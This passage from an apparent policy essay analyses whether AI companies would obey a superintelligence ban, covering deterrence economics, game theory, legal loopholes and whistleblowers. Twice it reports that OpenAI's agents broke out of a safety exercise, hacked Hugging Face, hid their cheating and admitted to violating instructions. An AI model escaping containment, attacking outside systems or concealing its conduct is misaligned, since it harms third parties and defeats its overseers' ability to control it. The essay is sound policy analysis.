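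None of this research suggests that most large firms commit serious crimes whenever they can get away with it. Coffee cites a count by *Fortune* magazine, which found that 11 per cent of 1,043 major American corporations had been involved in at least one case of bribery, fraud, price-fixing or a similar offence during the 1970s. The true share must have been higher, because *Fortune* could count only known cases. Karpoff and colleagues also estimate that only a minority of companies with foreign sales paid bribes. But even a small minority of cheats would be enough to defeat the ban.

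### What a secret superintelligence would be worth

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Anthropic was promoting a "$30 trillion total addressable market" before it sold shares to the public. An addressable market is all the revenue that sellers of a product could conceivably earn, so this figure is closer to a sales pitch than a forecast. Still, a profit of even 1 per cent of that sum would be $300 billion a year, well above the expected penalty of $175 billion.

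But a company couldn't make those sales openly, because advertising a superintelligence would reveal that the company had broken the ban. The gain in Becker's formula should therefore include only what the company could earn by using the system in secret, which could be a small fraction of its value on an open market. Suppose a superintelligence would be worth $3 trillion to a company that could sell it freely. With an expected penalty of $175 billion, breaking the ban would be profitable only if secret use earned the company more than about 6 per cent of that value.

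Six per cent doesn't seem out of reach. A company could use the hidden system to improve its legal products, trade on financial markets, or invent drugs and credit them to its human staff. Unreleased models already produce important results. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A company that was breaking the law could have hidden the source of the discovery, or the discovery itself.

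The more a company earned from a secret system, the more likely it would be to get caught, because rivals and regulators would start asking questions if it suddenly released products too advanced to have come from its permitted models. A cautious violator might make little use of the system and wait for the law to change. Congress can repeal even a "permanent" ban, and a company that already had a working system when it did so would be far ahead of the companies that had obeyed.

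### Could a company become too powerful to punish?

The second premise goes beyond money. If a company could use superintelligence to avoid punishment, the penalty would matter only until the project succeeded.

The idea comes mostly from writing about states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a country with the only superintelligence might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, leaving its rivals as outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors. Schmidt used to run Google, so at least one former head of a large technology company takes the possibility seriously. But he and his co-authors expect other states to sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres.

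A company would be easier to stop than a country. Its data centres are on land that a government controls, so the police could enter them or have the power cut off. To avoid being stopped, the company would need to keep the project secret until the end, be well ahead of everyone else, and have a superintelligence that obeyed it. It could not count on that obedience, given that OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked another firm.

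A company could also escape punishment if the government wanted the superintelligence more than it wanted to punish the people who built it. Trump has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A president with that view could pardon the executives and have the armed forces use the system, even if the law required destroying it. Executives who think they might be pardoned have less reason to fear prison.

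If success lets a company escape punishment, a regulator has to find the project before it is finished. With a 10 per cent chance of detection each year, the company is much less likely to be caught during a one-year project than a three-year one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a secret project would need less time, and the regulator would have fewer chances to find it.

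### The fear that rivals will cheat

The third premise has the most support inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies said each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow everyone down together.

Whether this pressure would lead companies to break a ban depends on what they want most. In what game theorists call an assurance game, each side would like to cooperate, but only if the other side does too. Here is a simple version for two companies, showing the payoffs for one of them. Higher numbers are better, and its rival faces the same choice.

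| | Rival obeys | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Company obeys** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company cheats** | 2 | 1 |

The company does best when both obey, because it then avoids a dangerous race and the risk of prosecution. It does worst if it obeys and its rival cheats. If it expects its rival to obey, it should obey too, since obeying scores 3 and cheating scores 2. If it expects its rival to cheat, it should cheat, since cheating scores 1 and obeying scores 0. Both obeying and both cheating are stable, so two companies that would each prefer that both stop could still end up racing.

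Let q be the probability the company assigns to its rival obeying. On average, obeying is worth 3q and cheating is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so the company does better to obey when q is above one half. This condition is much harder to meet with more rivals. If five companies could build superintelligence, and a single cheat among the other four would spoil the outcome, the company would have to think each of the four about 84 per cent likely to obey, because 0.84⁴ is roughly one half.

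When a ban is hard to verify, q stays low. Even an inspection that found nothing would therefore help, because it would give the other companies reason to believe that the inspected one had stopped.

If cheating alone were worth 4 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by cheating whatever its rival does, so reassurance would not help. The first premise, that the prize is worth more than any penalty, amounts to claiming that cheating alone is worth 4. Someone who expects companies to obey as long as they trust each other thinks it is worth less than 3.

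The number depends partly on how dangerous a company's leaders think superintelligence is. A leader convinced that it would kill everyone would have no reason to build it, even if a rival were cheating, but few leaders hold that view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A leader who believes both might consider a secret project responsible if a careless rival seemed likely to build superintelligence first.

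An American law would also not cover some rivals. A Chinese developer could keep working on superintelligence without breaking it, so q would be close to zero from the start for an American company that worried mainly about China. Only an agreement between governments could change that.

### What company heads asked for in 2026

In 2026, several company heads described their position in almost exactly the terms of an assurance game. At Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied, according to Robert Wright's account in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Semafor reported that he later called for a US standards body, and for a coordinated slowdown by the leading developers if the body's tests uncovered major risks.

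Amodei followed on 12 September with a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, whether or not anyone else did. The second step, limits on the speed of progress, would require other companies in democratic countries to take part, and the third would require agreement with authoritarian governments. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei.

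The White House offered the companies a weaker, voluntary accord, which they signed there on 29 September. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that its terms amounted to the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

On 30 November the company heads tried again. Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training runs, and impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. VandeHei and Allen quote him as explaining that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister,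 Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

VandeHei and Allen conclude that the companies don't trust themselves, or each other, to control what they are building. If so, a binding law might enable them to stop racing, and many would obey it once they believed the others were obeying too.

Sceptics see more self-interest in these calls. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies could afford its rules and start-ups couldn't. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first asked everyone to slow down. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei does, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier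 Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and only sometimes makes sacrifices for safety.

Game theory gives the sceptics some support. In the table above, a company that has decided to cheat gets 2 if its rival obeys and only 1 if its rival cheats. So it wants its rival to obey, and it has a reason to say in public that everyone should. Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). A company might therefore speak in favour of a ban whether or not it plans to obey it.

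Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence, and so far the sacrifices have been small. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. It also estimates that the waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that even the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would put it off by only about two months. These forecasts are very uncertain and come from a group that favours a pause, but such a group has little reason to understate how much a voluntary delay achieves unless the delay really does look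 inadequate.

The outside evaluators are stronger evidence. A company that meant to run a forbidden project would risk exposing it by giving outsiders the same access as employees, although it might manage to keep one small team hidden from them. Amodei presents the evaluators as the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable, which is what companies in an assurance game need. Anthropic has begun working with the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

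But none of the heads of the three leading companies asked for a ban in these statements. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Both promises depend on the company's own judgement of the danger, so neither covers the case in which Congress has banned superintelligence but the company is confident that it could build it safely.

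## The view that companies would obey on paper only

A company that was confident it could build superintelligence safely might be able to continue without breaking the law, by asking its lawyers for a version of the project that the ban's wording didn't cover. This is paper compliance, which means meeting the wording or formalities of a rule while continuing what lawmakers wanted to stop.

Paper compliance also changes Becker's calculation. A company caught running a secret project loses a great deal, but one with a respectable legal argument might lose much less, because a court could decide that it had misread the law in good faith and only order it to stop.

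### The comparison with tax

Katalina Hernandez (2025), in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, argues for this view from experience as a corporate lawyer at multinational technology companies. Hernandez criticizes campaigners who define the banned technology by its outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction, because such a rule might not apply until after the disaster, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

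Hernandez expects companies to treat such a ban the way multinationals treat tax law. A multinational can arrange its subsidiaries so that it pays far less tax than a small firm would, and prove with audited accounts that every step is legal. Hernandez estimates that companies get away with "maybe 80%" of what the law was meant to prevent. Hernandez also predicts that lawmakers would copy the EU's AI Act, which forbids companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but lets them build them internally. The Act relies mainly on fines, which a rich company can treat as a business expense.

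The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and probably a high one. The economists Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals moved about 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries into tax havens. A government can tolerate losing a third of a tax base, but it can't tolerate a similar rate of evasion of a superintelligence ban.

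The prediction about fines has turned out half right. Sanders and Casar want prison terms and would forbid development as well as sale. But fines are a large part of a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which was written by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, and introduced in Parliament by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, bills of this type very rarely become law.

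Under ControlAI's draft, a guilty company would pay up to 10 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover, or £18 million if that is more. For a company with sales of $50 billion and a market value of $1.5 trillion, the maximum would be $5 billion, or a third of 1 per cent of its value. Hernandez would call that a business expense. But the court would also have to confiscate the model and normally destroy it, so paying the fine would not let the company keep the model. Individuals could also go to prison for life.

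### What counts as superintelligence?

Lawmakers and campaigners have not agreed on a definition. Besides the two bills, there is ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* and a 2025 American bill, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, that would test advanced AI without banning it.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What lawyers would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Which domains, and which humans |
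| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | How anyone could know this before it happened |
| Kill switch amendment (UK) | Can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability | What counts as upending stability |
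| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify itself | How long, and how much modification |

Hernandez's objection to outcomes applies only partly to these definitions. Most of them depend on what a system *can* do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a catastrophe. But the prosecutor would still have to prove, without letting the system try, that it could overthrow a government.

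A company could argue about which tasks to count under the first test in the Sanders and Casar bill, though that test looks easier to apply because researchers already compare models with people. If a new model beat humans at 58 out of 100 kinds of mental work, the company's lawyers might add 20 more at which it does badly, such as comforting a frightened child or judging whether a witness is lying. The model would then beat humans at 58 out of 120, or 48 per cent, which is no longer "most". The lawyers could also insist on comparing the model with the best human specialists instead of average adults.

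A prosecutor would ask why the company added those 20 tasks after seeing the results, and would read out anything its executives had told investors about superhuman performance. That might persuade a jury. But under the rule of lenity, American judges should decide for the defendant when a criminal law remains seriously ambiguous. If honest experts would disagree about how to count the domains, the company has a good chance of winning.

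Another company might split its system into 50 specialist models, one for law, one for chemistry and so on, with a small program that sends each question to the right one. The company would argue that no single model beats humans in most domains. The prosecutor would reply that customers and staff use the 50 models as one system, which seems the stronger argument. The clause on "easily" modified systems in the sponsors' first summary would also cover a company that kept the 50 models separate but could connect them in an afternoon.

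The temporary pause sets a limit of 10^25 training operations, which leaves less to argue about, but a company could still train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, stop, and then train it with another 6 × 10^24 under a new name. The company would claim to have two systems below the limit, while the prosecutor would say that the second run continued the first, making one system trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The prosecutor's case would be harder to make if the first model only wrote training material for the second, because the second would then have started from scratch.

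### Can a court look past the wording?

Prosecutors would have one more argument in all three cases, because Sanders and Casar said in their first summary that they would punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause.

Such a clause might work like the American law on cash payments. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone who splits a payment into smaller ones to avoid the report commits a crime, even though each small payment would be legal alone. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a gambler who had split up $100,000, because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting it was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

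A circumvention clause would therefore be most useful against the company that split its training run, because that company was avoiding a numerical limit and would need to explain the odd split. It would help less in the dispute over domains, where the company openly says its system is legal. The clause also can't forbid all training close to the limit, since a company that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations because the limit is 10^25 has obeyed it.

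Tax authorities already have a version of this power, so the comparison with tax can also favour the ban. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory set up a company that existed for six days, solely to pay less tax on some shares. Her paperwork followed the rules for reorganising a business, but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court held that no real reorganisation had taken place. Congress wrote the principle into the tax code in 2010. Apart from its effect on tax, a transaction now has to change the taxpayer's position in a meaningful way and serve a substantial purpose. Anyone who fails the test pays a penalty, even if they acted in good faith.

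Japan's tax authority reportedly goes further than Western ones by keeping some rules vague on purpose and deciding for itself when a company has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers, but those answers do not protect anyone who exploits them in bad faith. An AI regulator could work the same way.

But these doctrines mostly determine who owes money. American courts are much more reluctant to imprison people for breaking the spirit of a law, and they can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to follow. So Congress would need to define precisely which acts could send an engineer to jail, though it could probably leave the grounds for revoking a company's charter vague.

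### Precise thresholds and strict liability

Hernandez also recommends precision, arguing that lawmakers should forbid specific precursors, meaning capabilities that a system would need before it became dangerous. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are less like prohibitions than Hernandez suggests, but they do give inspectors something to measure. Inspectors use the first two as rough estimates of how much material makes a bomb possible, and the missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement.

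Hernandez's example thresholds for AI are the ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale, and deceive systematically. Nobody can measure these. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating instructions, according to Axios. A prosecutor would call that systematic deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could call it one bad result in a safety exercise meant to find such results.

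Precise rules can also miss their purpose. A commenter on Hernandez's post cited the American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. In the commenter's view, much of the list concerned how a rifle looked, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. The commenter would rather have leaders forbid a long list of things, along with any new route to superintelligence. Hernandez replied that OpenAI's lawyers will get the written text, with instructions to find a way around it.

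The other half of Hernandez's remedy is strict liability, which means that a prosecutor or regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone acted on purpose or carelessly. European regulators can already fine a company for inadequate data security even if nobody has stolen any data. Strict liability would stop a company from pleading that it never expected its model to become so capable, but it would not settle whether the model exceeded the ban's limit.

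Such a ban would also be hard to enforce with long prison sentences. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man who owned a rifle that could fire automatically said he hadn't known it could, and faced up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew. An AI executive could similarly claim not to have known what a model could do, and would then have a reason not to test it carefully.

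ControlAI's draft tries to close that gap by also covering reckless development. It lists hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology as precursor skills. If a company's work materially improves one of them, the court presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence, then asks whether a reasonable person with the same expertise would have gone ahead. A company charged with deliberate development could not defend itself by saying that the work was a sideline to other research. The draft also bans companies from automating AI research, whatever their purpose.

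An improvement is "material" if a relevant expert would consider it a meaningful increase, so a rich company could hire experts to say that its improvement falls short of that. Drafting errors could also help companies. Section 13(9) of ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to ignore the required precautions, but the clause that sets the penalty refers to section 13(7), which deals with government reviews. A defence lawyer would certainly raise this mistake, though a judge would probably correct it because it is so obvious.

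### Compliance departments that impress judges

A company can also obey on paper by setting up committees and writing policies. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without clearly defining what employers had to do. She used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how they created equal opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules. She argued that these were visible signs of compliance that an employer could adopt while changing little about whom it hired and promoted.

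For *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and her colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated having a grievance procedure or a policy as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, without checking whether it did any good. Judges were most likely to do this when the person suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the organisation that the court couldn't observe.

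A court can't observe much of what a hard-to-verify ban covers. A frontier developer could set up a superintelligence review board, publish its procedures and keep minutes of every meeting, and a judge with no way to evaluate the model might rely on the minutes. But judges might defer to the company less than they would in a lawsuit brought by an employee, because a federal prosecutor has far more power than a typical employee with a grievance.

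Krawiec (2003), a law professor, criticised compliance programmes more broadly in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*. American sentencing guidelines reduce a company's fine if it has an effective compliance programme, and other areas of law offer similar discounts. Krawiec reviewed earlier research and found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct. She concluded that many are largely for show, that companies buy them to lower their liability, and that lawyers and consultants encourage this because they sell the programmes. She collected no new data, and the lack of good evidence that programmes work does not establish that they fail.

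Later work suggests that whether a compliance measure works depends on its design. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring women and black people into management, but employers who made particular people responsible for progress saw broad gains. An AI company's review board might similarly improve compliance with a ban if it had its own staff and could stop a training run.

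ControlAI seems to have expected compliance on paper only. Under its draft, following a voluntary code is no defence to a charge of deliberately developing superintelligence. But a judge must consider any steps the offender took to limit the risk when sentencing, so a well-documented safety programme would still be of some use to the offender.

### Moving, suing and lobbying

Companies can also avoid a ban openly. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI warn that American companies could respond to a ban on new data centres by building them in countries such as the United Arab Emirates or China. They cite a *New Yorker* report that Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's early days, suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war.

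They argue against banning data centres because companies could move them abroad, but they still think a country should ban superintelligence even if other countries don't, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that hosts it. Companies could move superintelligence research abroad too. To address this, they propose an international agreement that takes effect once enough countries have joined, with sanctions and export controls for those that stay out.

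Under their own bill, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence, but the ban would apply if a substantial part of the computing or organising took place in the country. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not avoid the ban by renting computers in Norway if it still organised the project from London, though it might do so by moving the whole project to Google's offices in California.

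Leaving the United States would be much harder. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily use existing powers to stop a frontier developer from leaving, and that alarmed security officials would demand it. In the comments, its author accepts that staff could probably move abroad, even to foreign companies, but not with the company's intellectual property. Companies in allied countries already hire from American developers without objection from the US government. So a gradual loss of researchers seems more likely than the departure of a whole company, and those researchers would have to rebuild much of what they left behind.

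Most companies would probably sue first. They could argue that "most domains" is too vague for a criminal law, or that the ban restricts speech, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government would have strong replies, but a judge might suspend the ban during the case. After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Unless Congress explicitly gave the new Department of Artificial Intelligence the power to define superintelligence, every definition it wrote could end up in court.

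A lawsuit is probably the form of resistance that would least worry a ban's supporters, because the company has to tell a court what it wants to do and everyone else learns from the ruling what the ban allows. The danger is what the company might build before the court rules.

Lobbying can weaken a ban before it takes effect. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the backers who promised more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that began work in 2025 and opposes strict AI regulation. People who helped write the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI told Hernandez that successive drafts grew weaker after comments from the big developers, because the writers feared that the companies wouldn't sign. According to Casar in Roll Call, some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Their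 objection reflects a reasonable worry about China, but waiting for an agreement would postpone the pause for as long as the negotiations lasted.

### How much would paper compliance slow development?

Even grudging obedience to the pause could delay a company by years, because 10^25 operations is a low limit. Suppose a frontier developer would otherwise use 10^27 operations to train its next model. To get the same result within the limit, it would need training methods 100 times more efficient.

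Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that gives a rough idea of how long that might take. OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. That would be a drop of nearly 600 times in about seven years, with the cost halving roughly every nine months. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement would take about five years.

| Way of counting training operations | Improvement still needed | Time needed |
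|---|---|---|
| The company counts every run honestly | 100 times | 5 years |
| It splits training into two runs and counts each separately | 50 times | 4 years 3 months |
| It splits training into ten runs | 10 times | 2 years 6 months |

The real times could differ a lot. Some of the fall in cost came from cheaper chips, which wouldn't help a company stay under a limit on operations, so progress could take longer. But AI now does part of the research, and companies could use their existing large models to train small ones, both of which could speed progress up. The pause might also end long before five years were up.

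The permanent ban has no such number, and complying with it on paper might cause very little delay. A company that relied on a favourable count of domains could keep its researchers, chips and plans. It would have to wait for the department to approve those plans, and it couldn't tell customers that its model outperformed people at nearly everything. These constraints would probably delay the research by only months, unless the department refused approval.

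## Employees: could a forbidden project stay secret?

A company that exploits a loophole in the ban can work openly, but one that plainly breaks the ban has to hide the project from the regulator, and it can't hide it from everyone working on it. The public reports on models such as GPT-4 and Gemini each credit hundreds of people. If one person on a forbidden project gave the authorities good evidence, the regulator's poor chance of finding the project on its own would no longer matter. The detection probability in Becker's formula therefore depends heavily on how many employees know about the project and how likely each is to reveal it.

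### Why large employers rarely cheat on payroll tax

Tax evasion is the most useful model of this problem. Audits are rare and fines are modest, yet employees of large companies pay nearly all the income tax they owe. American taxpayers evade about 56 per cent of the tax on income that nobody else reports to the government, but less than 5 per cent where an employer or a bank reports most of it. An employer and its staff could agree to report lower wages and share the savings. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) explains why such deals tend to fail in large firms.

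A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see them. Suppose that N employees know the firm is cheating, and that each has a small probability ε of revealing it, perhaps after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance that they all stay quiet is (1 − ε)^N, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − ε)^N

An exposed firm has to repay the tax it evaded, plus a fine of θ times that tax. So for every dollar it evades, it loses 1 + θ dollars if somebody talks. Evasion stops paying once the expected loss reaches a dollar, which happens when

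(1 − ε)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ)

If the fine equals the evaded tax, θ is 1 and the right-hand side is one half. With ε at 1 per cent, 69 insiders are then enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the gain is ten times the fine, θ is 0.1 and the number rises to 239. Even a weak fine can deter cheating in a big firm, because exposure also takes away the gain.

The result is very sensitive to ε, which nobody can observe directly.

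| Chance that each insider talks | Insiders needed if the fine equals the gain | Insiders needed if the gain is ten times the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 239 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,397 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 23,978 |

A government can also pay people to talk. In another version of the model, a whistleblower receives a share δ of everything the government recovers. An employee then stays quiet only if their share of the evaded tax is at least δ. The shares add up to one, so when there are more than 1/δ employees, at least one would do better by talking, and the scheme collapses. The US tax authority pays 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers in large cases. In the model, a 15 per cent reward is enough to break a scheme with seven or more employees, and a 30 per cent reward is enough for four or more.

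Random audits in Denmark fit this explanation, since firms with more employees evaded a smaller share of their tax. But large firms also differ from small ones in other ways, such as having banks and shareholders who want to see proper accounts.

The model is less encouraging when only a few people know. If employees know only about their own pay, the firm can still cheat for a group small enough that exposure stays unlikely, and it would choose its highest-paid employees, who have the most tax to save. A tax authority can tolerate this because a few dozen people earn a tiny fraction of a big company's wages, but a few dozen researchers with enough chips might be all that a superintelligence project needs. With ε at 1 per cent and a fine equal to the gain, a project known to 50 people would still profit the company on average. Kleven and colleagues point out that illegal corporate tax shelters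 already work like this, in that a few accountants understand them and the savings per insider are very large.

### What is different about an AI project

One assumption of the model fits a hard-to-verify ban well, which is that the government discovers nothing unless an insider talks. Several others don't.

A company caught evading taxes has to pay back what it gained, but an AI company caught running a secret system might keep what it had already earned from it. If those earnings were larger than the penalty, the project would be profitable no matter how many employees knew about it.

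An AI whistleblower would also have a harder time proving a violation than a payroll whistleblower, who can hand over the true wage records for an auditor to compare with the tax return. Training logs would be good evidence that a company had exceeded the pause's limit of 10^25 operations, but weaker evidence that it had broken the permanent ban, because its lawyers could still dispute whether the model beat humans in "most domains".

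Tax authorities also get the same wage figure from the employer and the employee, and a mismatch triggers an audit. Training runs have no such second report, but a regulator could require research managers and data-centre managers to report separately how much computing each project used. A false report would then need the cooperation of both groups.

Assuming that employees decide independently whether to talk probably overstates the chance of exposure, because a company would favour people who believed in a forbidden project when choosing its staff. Suppose there is an even chance that a team of 100 is completely loyal, and that otherwise each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of talking. Each member's average chance of talking is still 1 per cent, but the chance of exposure is 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if every member independently had a 1 per cent chance.

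Staff turnover makes a forbidden project harder to keep secret, because every researcher who leaves still knows about it and every replacement has to be told. Former employees also have less to lose by talking. Japan uses this in tax enforcement, according to Kleven and colleagues, by letting laid-off workers claim unemployment benefits even if their employer never paid its contributions, so that the claim reveals the evasion. AI researchers change jobs often. John Schulman, for example, helped found OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic and then to a third developer, Thinking Machines. A rival that hired someone from a forbidden project would know about it and have a motive to report it.

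### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, journalists and non-financial regulators in 13 per cent each, auditors in 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, in only 7 per cent.

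The true figure for employees may be higher, because journalists sometimes get their stories from employees' secret tips. But 17 per cent is a share of only the frauds that came out. The chance that an employee will expose a fraud is unknown, because nobody can count the companies where everyone kept quiet.

Money seems to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Health care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between industries. Employees who won rewards under the Act received $46.7 million on average.

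Most whistleblowers get no such reward and suffer badly for speaking up. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent alleged that they had been fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties. In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Many of those who came forward said, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

After the Enron scandal, Congress gave corporate whistleblowers legal protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law led more employees to come forward, though they had only about two years of data from after it passed. The contrast with health care suggests that a ban's supporters should care at least as much about rewarding whistleblowers as about protecting them from being fired.

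Fear of prosecution may also help. For many employee whistleblowers, the more important benefit of coming forward was avoiding legal liability for a fraud they were involved in. The Sanders and Casar bill could give engineers the same incentive, because those who stayed on a forbidden project would risk up to 20 years in prison. The incentive would work best if prosecutors promised leniency to the first person to report, since an engineer who had already worked on the project for a year might otherwise be afraid to confess.

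### How often do secrets leak?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how likely each person who knows a secret is to reveal it in a given year. He used the number of people involved and the years before exposure for three secrets that eventually came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance; the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over faulty forensic evidence at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million. At that rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have only a 4 per cent chance of coming out within ten years.

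These numbers are rough at best. Grimes could use only exposed secrets, so the true rate for all secrets may be lower. But the calculation counted about 30,000 people as insiders to the surveillance programme, when far fewer knew the details, which makes the real insiders look more discreet than they were. Grimes wanted to show that even very discreet people couldn't have hidden something as big as a faked moon landing, so a low estimate suited that purpose. The highest of the three estimates was roughly 1 in 4,000, about 60 times the lowest. The journal also published a correction to the paper's mathematics.

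Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a closer comparison, because a large company hid an engineering project that its staff knew was illegal. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. *Der Spiegel* reported in October 2015 that at least 30 managers had been involved, a figure Volkswagen rejected. American sales began in 2008, and for about six years no insider exposed the software. If 30 people had each had a 1 per cent chance of talking every year, the chance that at least one would talk within six years would have been 84 per cent. This is only one company, but it suggests that ε, each insider's chance of talking, can be well below 1 per cent a year.

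Researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment and measured nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit. California's air regulator then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year. Volkswagen later admitted in its American plea agreement that an employee told officials about the software used to cheat emissions tests in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions.

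A secret AI project has no exhaust for researchers to measure, so an investigation might never start. But the employee's confession suggests that people who would never call a regulator may answer truthfully when an official asks them a direct question. That is a good reason to hold the routine interviews that Scher and colleagues propose, even when the regulator suspects nothing.

### What AI employees have been willing to do

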